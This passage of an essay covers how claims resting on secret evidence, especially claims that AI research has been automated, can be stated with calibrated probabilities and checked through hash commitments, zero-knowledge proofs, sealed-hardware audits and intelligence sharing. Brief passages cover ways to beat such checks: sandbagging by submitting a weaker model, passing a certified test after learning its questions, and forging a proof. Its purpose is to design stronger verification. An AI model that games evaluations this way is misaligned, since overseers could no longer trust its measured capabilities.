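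Opposed reviewers would often disagree in this field. Writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A reviewer's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement, and society can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis it can't see. Her argument is about risk, but much of it also applies to the causes of a research speed-up, where METR could offer only a tentative guess at AI's share.

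A split verdict can still be useful if the reviewers jointly publish which facts they all accept and where they disagree. Suppose they agreed that models had run 70% of a company's experiments but disagreed about whether those experiments mattered. Outside researchers could then debate whether the experiments mattered without seeing the logs or having to wonder whether the company had made up the 70%.

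## Saying how sure the declarant is

People who have seen all the secret evidence can still be unsure what it shows, and outsiders need to know how unsure they are. Intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for decades and now use two scales. The first is likelihood, which is how probable the declarant thinks the finding is. The second is analytic confidence, which is how good the declarant thinks the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood are.

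Suppose two companies each estimate a 70% chance that they have crossed a threshold, and each is about to run one more experiment. The first has two years of consistent records, so it expects the result to move its estimate only to 72% or 67%. The second relies on a small staff survey, so it expects its estimate to move to 90% or 40%. The likelihood is the same today, but the first company has much more confidence in it. A regulator who acts on anything above 50% could act on the first company's estimate at once, but might wait for the second company's experiment if waiting would do little harm.

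If nobody can wait or learn more, confidence matters much less, because 70% is then the best estimate available in both cases. The two scales also aren't fully independent. A company with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain, so readers should be suspicious of a company that reports both near certainty and low confidence.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped approve the wording and later ran the CIA's estimates office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved it with him what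 odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

They had accepted the same phrase while holding different judgements. Members of a company's safety committee could easily do the same with "AI may well be driving much of our progress", and they might never find out that they disagreed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to attach odds to eleven expressions, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The other three were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no adjectives in front of it.

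Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the precision anyway, which Kent admitted. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reported a survey that supported both sides. People broadly agreed about "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed a lot about other expressions.

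### The present rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, now requires a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, divides likelihood into seven bands. Britain's equivalent, the "probability yardstick", appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

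| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% |
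| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

British analysts devised their first yardstick in the early 2000s, and a UK Government news story describes how Defence Intelligence used this vocabulary in its public updates on the war in Ukraine. The British term "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. It can also mislead anyone comparing the two countries' assessments. If both thought there was a 42% chance that a foreign laboratory had automated its research, the Americans would call it "unlikely" and the British would call it a "realistic possibility", so people would probably think they disagreed.

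The American directive doesn't define the confidence levels. Their usual meanings come from notes that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, has attached to them:

- High confidence means that the information is good, or that the subject allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and from credible sources, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence.
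- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

British analysts use the same three levels, but they also consider how rigorous the analysis was and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility would matter a lot for AI research. A company's excellent records from the spring could still justify only moderate confidence about the autumn, because different models would be doing the work by then.

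ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. It also expects analysts to explain why they are uncertain, point out significant disagreements between agencies and, where appropriate, say what would change their minds. Practice may be looser. A former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The analyst also complained that it asks people to judge probabilities to within five points, though only the bands at the two ends are that narrow.

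### The origins of COVID-19

In 2021 the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported its agencies' judgements on whether the virus had first infected people through an animal or a laboratory accident. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three others couldn't settle on either.

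The agency with moderate confidence may not have thought its answer more probable than the others thought theirs. Both camps called their preferred explanation "most likely", which isn't one of the directive's terms. With only two explanations, it could mean 51% or 90%.

The reason for the low confidence was more informative than the label. During a two-day exercise, analysts compared individual reports with both explanations and found that most fitted either one. By Bayes' theorem, such evidence barely changes the odds, so the answer depends heavily on what people thought beforehand, and the agencies differed on that. Those favouring an animal origin pointed to earlier outbreaks that had started that way, while the agency favouring a laboratory origin stressed the inherent risks of coronavirus research.

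The text also shows how easily qualifications get lost. Its summary said that most agencies judged with low confidence that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered, which broke ODNI's rule against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence. The main text left out the "probably". The summary, in turn, left out a "probably" that the main text included when discussing whether Chinese officials had known about the virus before the outbreak.

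By June 2023 the Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory accident, though for different reasons, and the CIA was still undecided. ODNI (2023) listed these positions in a report required by Congress but gave no confidence levels, so readers couldn't tell a firm view from a weak one.

The CIA first took a position on the origin of COVID-19 in January 2025. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. It had no new intelligence. William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked the analysts for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. His successor, John Ratcliffe, released the result two days after taking office.

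Some journalists explained the label well. Fortune (2025) told readers that low confidence suggested deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence. But the Daily Mail ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated misleading. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thought a laboratory origin was unlikely.

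Politicians went further than the headline writers. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under a title that treated the laboratory origin as a fact, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. A related statement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) said research at the Wuhan laboratory was "now widely viewed" as the source of the leak, but not by whom. Neither text gave a likelihood or a confidence level. Directive 203 covers analysis and doesn't bind press officers, but few readers would know the difference when analysis and press releases come from the same office.

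Whether the published levels reflected what the analysts thought is also disputed. In May 2026 James Erdman III, a CIA officer, testified that between 2021 and 2023 the agency's scientific analysts had repeatedly judged a laboratory leak most likely. *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*, from the campaigning newsroom U.S. Right to Know, reports his allegation that managers suppressed or altered those conclusions. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Congress was never told. If Erdman is right, "undecided" was the managers' position, and the public should have been told that the analysts dissented.

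In November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer claimed the intelligence reports stayed readable after redaction. That would undercut ODNI's position that it can't release more. Nearly seven years after the outbreak, it is still unclear which agency was right.

### What readers make of the words

We can't tell how much of the confusion in the COVID case came from the wording and how much from politics, but experiments can isolate the effect of wording. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested Directive 203's terms on 924 people online. One group read statements containing only the words, such as "very unlikely". Another saw the official range in brackets straight after the words. A third group could open a table of the ranges, and a fourth could see the range by moving the cursor over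 the term. Readers who saw only the words interpreted them in line with the official meaning 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets, this rose to 66%. The table and the pop-up made little difference, presumably because few people used them.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found similar results for statements from the United Nations' climate panel, across 24 countries and 17 languages. People who saw only the words took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's. A declarant that writes "very likely" and defines it in an appendix should therefore expect many readers to take it to mean something weaker.

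Expressing confidence as a number might do harm if it made a guess look like a measurement. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics had feared. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate. This suggests that a company should publish numbers but train the people who produce them.

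Confidence levels have a different problem, because one label covers several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) separate three in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, each affected professionals' decisions differently, so people can understand the distinctions when someone spells them out. Readers who see only "low confidence" can't tell which of the three is the reason for it. The American government often states "high confidence" without stating a likelihood, as it did when it blamed Syria's government for a chemical attack in 2013, and this encourages people to treat confidence and likelihood as one scale.

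### A model statement

These results suggest what a good declaration would look like. The company and its figures are invented:

> We judge it likely (about 70%) that we have crossed our published threshold for AI research automation. That threshold is progress at least twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, with automation a substantial cause. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have only five months of data and our two main measures disagree, with one showing a speed-up of 2.4 times and the other 1.8. Our main reason for doubt is that our computing power grew by half over the same period, and we can't yet separate its effect from that of automation. Our computing group puts the chance at only 35%, because it expects most of the speed-up to disappear once we account for the new hardware. In March we will finish an experiment in which half of our teams work without AI agents on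 an unchanged computing budget. We will raise our estimate to about 90% if those teams fall well behind the others, and lower it to about 40% if they don't. We will publish the new estimate either way.

Readers can check whether these figures fit together. If the estimate is 70% now and will become either 90% or 40%, the company must think there is a 60% chance that the experiment will support the finding. If it had promised to move to either 90% or 75%, its current estimate of 70% would already be too low.

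The percentage is in the first sentence because journalists will probably quote that sentence and may quote nothing else. ODNI's rule puts the confidence level in its own sentence, which makes it easier to leave out. The CIA's single sentence on COVID broke that rule, but anyone quoting it in full had to include "low confidence". The Daily Mail still left it out, and a declarant can't do much about headlines except give reporters a number to use.

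Now suppose that the company's lawyers and press officers rewrite the statement:

> We assess with low to moderate confidence that AI may now be significantly accelerating our research. There is a serious possibility that we have crossed, or will soon cross, an important threshold. Some colleagues disagree, and the situation is changing quickly. We will keep monitoring it closely.

This version sounds more cautious, but hardly anything could show that it was wrong. A company could use "may" and "serious possibility" whether it thought the chance was 20% or 80%. "Have crossed, or will soon cross" mixes a claim about the present with a forecast that has no date. The version also leaves out which threshold the company means and the fact that its computing power grew.

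The account of the dissent has lost the most detail. As with the "some" in the Iraq white paper, readers can't tell who disagrees. Here they also can't tell in which direction, because "some colleagues" could be people who think the company crossed the threshold months ago.

### Thresholds, track records and weasels

A company can report a probability and still make a yes-or-no decision about a safeguard, if it decides in advance how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before the safeguard applies. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the company has crossed the threshold. The safeguard is then worth having whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10%. A company that put the chance at 30% should announce that it has probably not crossed the threshold and apply the safeguard anyway. Courts similarly turn uncertain evidence into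 verdicts, using a lower standard of proof for a civil claim than for a criminal charge.

Existing policies don't include this number. Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a "plausible" cause of a doubling in the pace of progress, but doesn't specify how probable a plausible cause has to be. METR called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, while Anthropic concluded that it was still below the threshold. Because neither gave a percentage, we can't tell whether they disagreed. Someone who put the chance at 30% could sincerely agree with both.

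Burns's request to the CIA's analysts came from the same wish for a clear answer. ODNI partly supports him, because it tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to minimise the risk of being wrong. But "more likely" could have meant 52% or 75%. With a number, Burns would have had his answer and everyone else could have seen how close the decision was.

A more serious objection is that nobody has a track record in judging whether AI research has been automated. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims they consider 70% likely turn out to be true. Checking this takes many judgements with known outcomes, and a company may make only one such declaration.

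Intelligence analysts have done well when their forecasts were checked. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The analysts were well calibrated, and their errors came mostly from being less sure than they should have been. Fine distinctions in probability can also carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarser categories that ordinary phrases express, including the agencies' own. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which is evidence against the complaint that Directive 203's bands are too fine.

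Everyone could later observe the events in these forecasts, but the cause of a speed-up may stay as uncertain as the origin of COVID-19. A company could still build a partial record on smaller questions. Each quarter, its assessors could forecast the next model's score on an internal test, the share of experiments that AI will run, or the figure that an outside reviewer will reach. After two years, outsiders would know whether events the assessors gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A bad record would be a strong reason to discount the declaration, though a good one wouldn't guarantee good judgement about causes.

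The last objection is that hedging protects the declarant from ever being wrong. Kent called this habit the "lurking weasel". He thought analysts used phrases like "serious possibility" to convey a meaning without taking responsibility for it, and he wanted each judgement to be "unmistakably ours".

A series of 60% judgements can be proved wrong, even though a single one can't. If a company's 60% judgements were honest and independent of one another, ten in a row would turn out false only about once in 10,000 times. Scoring can also penalise vagueness. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone who answers 80% for events that happen 80% of the time averages 0.16.

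Confidence levels are harder to score, and they give the declarant a second way to excuse a wrong finding. If a finding that the company judged very likely turns out to be false, the company can say it had only low confidence in that judgment. Outsiders can test this excuse by tracking how the company's estimates change. Low confidence should mean that new evidence could change an estimate a lot. If the company's low-confidence estimates change no more than its high-confidence ones as evidence comes in, its confidence levels are uninformative.

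## Technical ways to prove something without publishing it

Reviewers' verdicts and stated probabilities require the public to trust somebody's judgement. Cryptography can replace a small part of that trust with a check that anyone can run, including people who think the declarant is lying.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A declarant can therefore publish the fingerprint now, which cryptographers call a commitment, and publish the file later so that outsiders can check that nobody rewrote it in between.

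Suppose a company asks 200 researchers whether AI did most of their work last month. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before the survey, it writes down the questions, the names of the people it will ask and the rule for counting unclear answers, and publishes the fingerprint of that file.
2. When the answers arrive, and before anyone follows them up, it saves them in a second file with a long random number and publishes that fingerprint too.
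3. It announces that 130 people said yes.
4. A year later, when the answers are no longer sensitive, it publishes both files. Outsiders check the fingerprints and recount.

The second file contains a random number as well as the total because otherwise a reader could fingerprint all 201 possible totals and see which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that the owner can't later pass off a different file as the original.

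Step 2 would have been useful for Anthropic's February survey. If the company had committed to the first answers before it messaged five of the respondents, it could later have proved what those answers were.

The company can reveal a single answer and prove that it belonged to the original set without opening the whole file. To do this, it fingerprints each answer separately and combines the fingerprints into one. An auditor could then choose 30 of the 200 answers at random and ask the employees who gave them whether the record was right. If the company had altered 20 answers, the auditor would find at least one of them about 97% of the time.

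A dishonest company could also commit to ten versions of the survey and reveal only the most flattering. The remedy is a public ledger whose entries are never removed. Anthropic (2026) keeps one for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries, each the fingerprint of one finding. Anthropic reveals the details once the software's maintainers have had time to respond. If it withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list with a mark. However, the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a fingerprint first appeared, so a sceptic should count only from the day when somebody outside the company could have saved a copy.

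Nothing forces a company to open a commitment, but everyone can see from a labelled fingerprint that the evidence exists. This weakens the excuse Dye identified, because a silent company can no longer be mistaken for one that never ran the survey.

An intelligence agency could use the same method by publishing a fingerprint of a classified assessment now and releasing the assessment decades later, when its source is safe. But this method would not have exposed the omissions from the Iraq white paper, because a fingerprint of the full estimate would have been consistent with any summary.

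### Comparing warheads

Some evidence can never be disclosed. Arms control inspectors face this problem when a country offers a nuclear warhead for dismantling. They need to know that the warhead is real, but the country won't let them learn how it works. One proposed solution was an "information barrier", a device that takes detailed measurements and shows the inspector only the result. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, objects that such barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify.

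*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) proposes an alternative that avoids measuring the secret. It compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector places detectors behind the object and shines neutrons through it. The neutron counts alone would form a picture, like an X-ray, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that the reference warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If the total is 5,000 and the warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through at one spot, the host loads that detector with 3,200. A genuine warhead then produces a blank picture, apart from random noise, while a fake leaves a pattern.

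The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector chooses at random which one goes behind the reference warhead. If one set suits a fake, it has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead and exposing the fraud. A cheat would survive five rounds about once in 32 attempts. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

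The 2014 results were calculations, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) described a laboratory version. The system could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. However, it depends on a genuine reference warhead. If the reference is fake, every matching fake will pass, so inspectors would need another reason to trust it, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile.

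### Zero-knowledge proofs

The warhead test is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a method from computer science for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe adapting them to warheads.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two hidden numbers and outputs their total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but readers can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

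The company in the survey example could use a longer program that fingerprints the hidden file and counts the yeses. It would publish the program and run it on the file, while other software turned every step into equations. Random challenges would then test the equations, much as the inspector's choice tests the detectors, and a false step would almost certainly fail. This would produce a short proof that the file committed to in June contains 200 answers, at least 130 of them yes. Anyone could check the proof in seconds at most, without the company revealing the file. But the proof would not show whether the staff had answered under pressure.

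### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) that earlier estimates required (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). They withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the computer, to avoid giving attackers a guide, and used a zero-knowledge proof to support the claim instead.

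An appendix to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the exact statements, which are narrower than the announcement. In one, Google says it has a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the step that accounts for most of the attack's computation. It says the circuit needs at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, which are the resource-intensive operations, and computes 9,024 test sums correctly.

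Google could not choose easy sums for the test, because the program generated the sums from the secret circuit itself. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 10^39, so it would not be feasible to keep tweaking a bad circuit until it passed.

Anyone can get from this step to the whole attack with known arithmetic. The attack needs 28 additions, each requiring about 200,000 gates for looking up values on top of those for the addition itself. The total is roughly 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced. The proof does not cover the most newsworthy claim, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in minutes. That claim depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

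About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that looked better than Google's. It exploited mistakes in Google's checking program that made the program miscount and certify a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claim was unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who understand it, rather than eliminating it. The firm could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program, so a declarant who offers a proof but keeps the checking program secret deserves little credit for it.

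### Proofs about AI models

Running a large AI model involves far more arithmetic than counting survey answers, and proving the result takes much longer than producing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens takes almost 15 minutes. Proving a step of fine-tuning, a form of further training, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

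Reported proving speeds vary widely. One system proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, while the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If an AI agent produced 10 million tokens during a research project, proving them would take 40 days at the first speed and about two days at the second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only random samples of the model's calculations, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. None of the four vendors covered in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs of model output, and the paper rates the technique "Requires R&D".

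### Testing a hidden model in sealed hardware

Secure hardware is faster and closer to practical use. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area with encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner can't look inside. The chip also signs a statement of exactly which software it ran.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a procedure for testing models. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The sealed area starts up and proves to both sides which software it contains. The company then sends its model and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted. The sealed area runs the test, releases a single score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. That statement goes into a public log, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

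The prototype worked, but it ran on ordinary processors and cost about 22 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. It also needed a compressed copy of a small open model, which scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model. Everyone had to trust Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a double-blind evaluation of one of its own models, in which outside evaluators couldn't see the model and Google couldn't see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators were the institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This was an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and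 Britain's AI Safety Institute, which used only public material. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and the test ran on Google's own cloud.

A test of research automation would be much harder to seal, because an AI researcher might need days, hundreds of chips and access to the company's code, whereas Flash-Lite only had to answer prompts. Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure graphics chips they considered couldn't yet work together on one model.

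### Repeating the result in public

The easiest way to deal with secret evidence is to make it unnecessary by publishing a comparable result. On June 1, two months after Google's announcement, a French researcher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), which contains circuits that anyone can inspect. They need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and at least 6.5% fewer Toffoli gates. People no longer had to rely on Google's proof to believe that such circuits were possible.

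Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the hidden method, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney admitted that his team's earlier papers had contained the key ideas. He also gave three reasons why such secrets don't last. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Thieves and governments also learn from the announcement whom to coerce. He now thinks researchers "should just publish openly". All three reasons apply to a company that announces it has automated its research but won't explain how.

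The hidden result also inspired a public contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to improve the same kind of circuit. A program that anyone could run scored each entry. By late July they had a version suited to the full attack. It used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates, both below Google's figures, though the comparison is inexact because the teams count resources differently.

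A company could demonstrate automated research in the same way. It could set a released model a public research task, such as training a small model to a given score with as little computing as possible, and publish the instructions, the budget and every attempt. If outsiders got similar results, they would have good evidence of what the model can do, and the company would have revealed little. The company's unreleased models are probably stronger, so the result would set a minimum for what those models can do.

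The contest also shows the limits of this approach. Its task suited AI agents because a program could score every attempt, but people still chose much of the direction. Nobody has a comparable program for scoring research strategy. No public experiment can show what share of the work AI did inside a company last spring.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The gap between what someone has proved and what they want the public to believe depends on the claim. The examples here are invented.

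| Claim | What a proof could show | What outsiders would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most of our researchers say AI does most of their work | The count is right for the answers in the committed file | That the company recorded the answers honestly and staff answered freely |
| Our model scored 85% on the agreed test | The model with this fingerprint got this score | That it is the company's strongest model, and that the test resembles research |
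| AI ran 312 of our 520 experiments | The committed logs give these totals | That the logs are complete and record correctly who did what |
| AI has doubled the speed of our research | The published formula gives 2 for the committed data | That the formula measures progress, and that AI is the cause |

Completeness is the hardest to prove, because fingerprints don't reveal files the company left out. A company could make omissions riskier by committing to its logs every day, before it knew which days would look good. Reviewers could then compare the logs with the electricity or computing time the company had used. If the logs accounted for only half of it, reviewers could ask about the rest.

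A proven score can still mislead. Luck and colleagues showed that a model whose maker knew the questions in advance can pass a cryptographically certified test and then do far worse on new questions. Keeping the questions hidden, as in the Google DeepMind pilot, addresses that problem but doesn't help if the test is badly chosen. For example, a model could get full marks for writing experimental code and still be unable to decide which experiments are worth running.

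Choosing which model to test raises the same difficulty as choosing the reference warhead. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could submit a weaker model and get a valid proof of its low score. A reviewer inside the company could make this harder by comparing the tested model's fingerprint with those of the models researchers actually use. This would require much less access than a full review, but it would still depend on the company showing the reviewer every model it had.

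## Convincing allied governments

Cryptographic proofs matter less to an allied government than to people who will never see the evidence, because its officials have security clearances and can often see some of it. Its analysts can also compare the declarant's material with their own intelligence.

Allies may also lose more than the public by acting on a false finding. Suppose the United States concludes that a Chinese laboratory has automated its AI research, and asks the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from servicing machines in China. Agreeing would cost the Netherlands €3 billion and, if the finding is true, spare it €10 billion of harm, so the Dutch should agree only if they think the finding is more than 30% likely to be true. If the same restrictions would cost the United States €500 million and also spare it €10 billion of harm,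 Americans should favour them at any probability above 5%. If both governments put the chance at 20%, the United States would favour the restrictions and the Netherlands would oppose them. The Dutch could then ask for more evidence without doubting anyone's honesty.

### How governments share secrets

American agencies often write a secret report in two versions separated by a "tearline", with the more sensitive version above the line and the main points below it in a form that allies may read. The lower version is a redacted summary for experts, and it lets them check less than other tools do. The ally's analysts can see whether it fits what they already know, but not whether the source was a tapped telephone or a diplomat prone to boasting.

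| Tool | What the ally receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version at a lower classification | The main points, without the sources | Whether they fit its own intelligence |
| Joint assessment | A text that its own analysts help to write | The reasoning, the rival explanations and the dissents |
| Briefing in person | Answers to questions, and sometimes a look at the originals | Whether the briefers can defend their conclusion |

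A joint assessment is usually the best of these if each side contributes some evidence of its own, because an ally without its own evidence is only checking the argument.

A briefing depends more on trust. In October 1962 President Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to show Charles de Gaulle photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Sherman Kent went with him. By most accounts, de Gaulle accepted the American claim before he looked at the pictures.

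A government that shares intelligence with an ally normally controls where it goes next. Under this rule, called originator control, the ally needs permission to show the material to a third country, a court or its own parliament. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. American officials objected, and British ministers later cited the damage to intelligence sharing when arguing for closed hearings, which Parliament approved in 2013.

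Originator control makes governments more willing to share intelligence, but it also makes that intelligence harder to check. An ally whose intelligence service employs few AI specialists can't take the material to a university without permission. The rule can also hide that two reports have the same origin. Suppose Canada thinks a finding is 20% likely to be true, then hears supporting reports from Washington and London, each three times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false. Canada's estimate should rise to 69% if the reports are independent, but only to 43% if London is repeating what Washington told it.

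### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes the disclosure dilemma of a state that can prove a violation of international rules only by exposing how it found out. Revealing the proof would bring "incrimination benefits", such as international pressure on the violator, but also "adaptation costs", because the violator and others would learn how to avoid detection. The dilemma requires both, since a state with nothing to gain would stay silent and one whose targets couldn't adapt would have no reason to hold back the proof.

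In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but it kept them to itself. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy had published the photographic evidence. Five months later, a memorandum from the CIA's estimates office, which Carnegie and Carson quote, complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

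Removing the sensitive details doesn't solve the problem, because allies often need those details to believe the claim. Even releasing some raw evidence may not convince them. In June 2019 the American military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian crew taking an unexploded mine off an oil tanker. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and the United States published nothing to corroborate them.

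Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. A state shows its evidence to the body's experts, who test it against other information and publish only their conclusion. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked partly in this way. When Germany published drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian forces moved the bodies. The tribunal later developed ways to protect confidential evidence, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević.

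Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on nuclear weapons. They combined data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, with an analysis of every known case of proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The second result is harder to accept than the first, because governments became more worried about hidden programmes after inspectors uncovered Iraq's in 1991, and that worry could have both improved the agency's security and reduced proliferation in other ways.

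### The atomic agency and Iran

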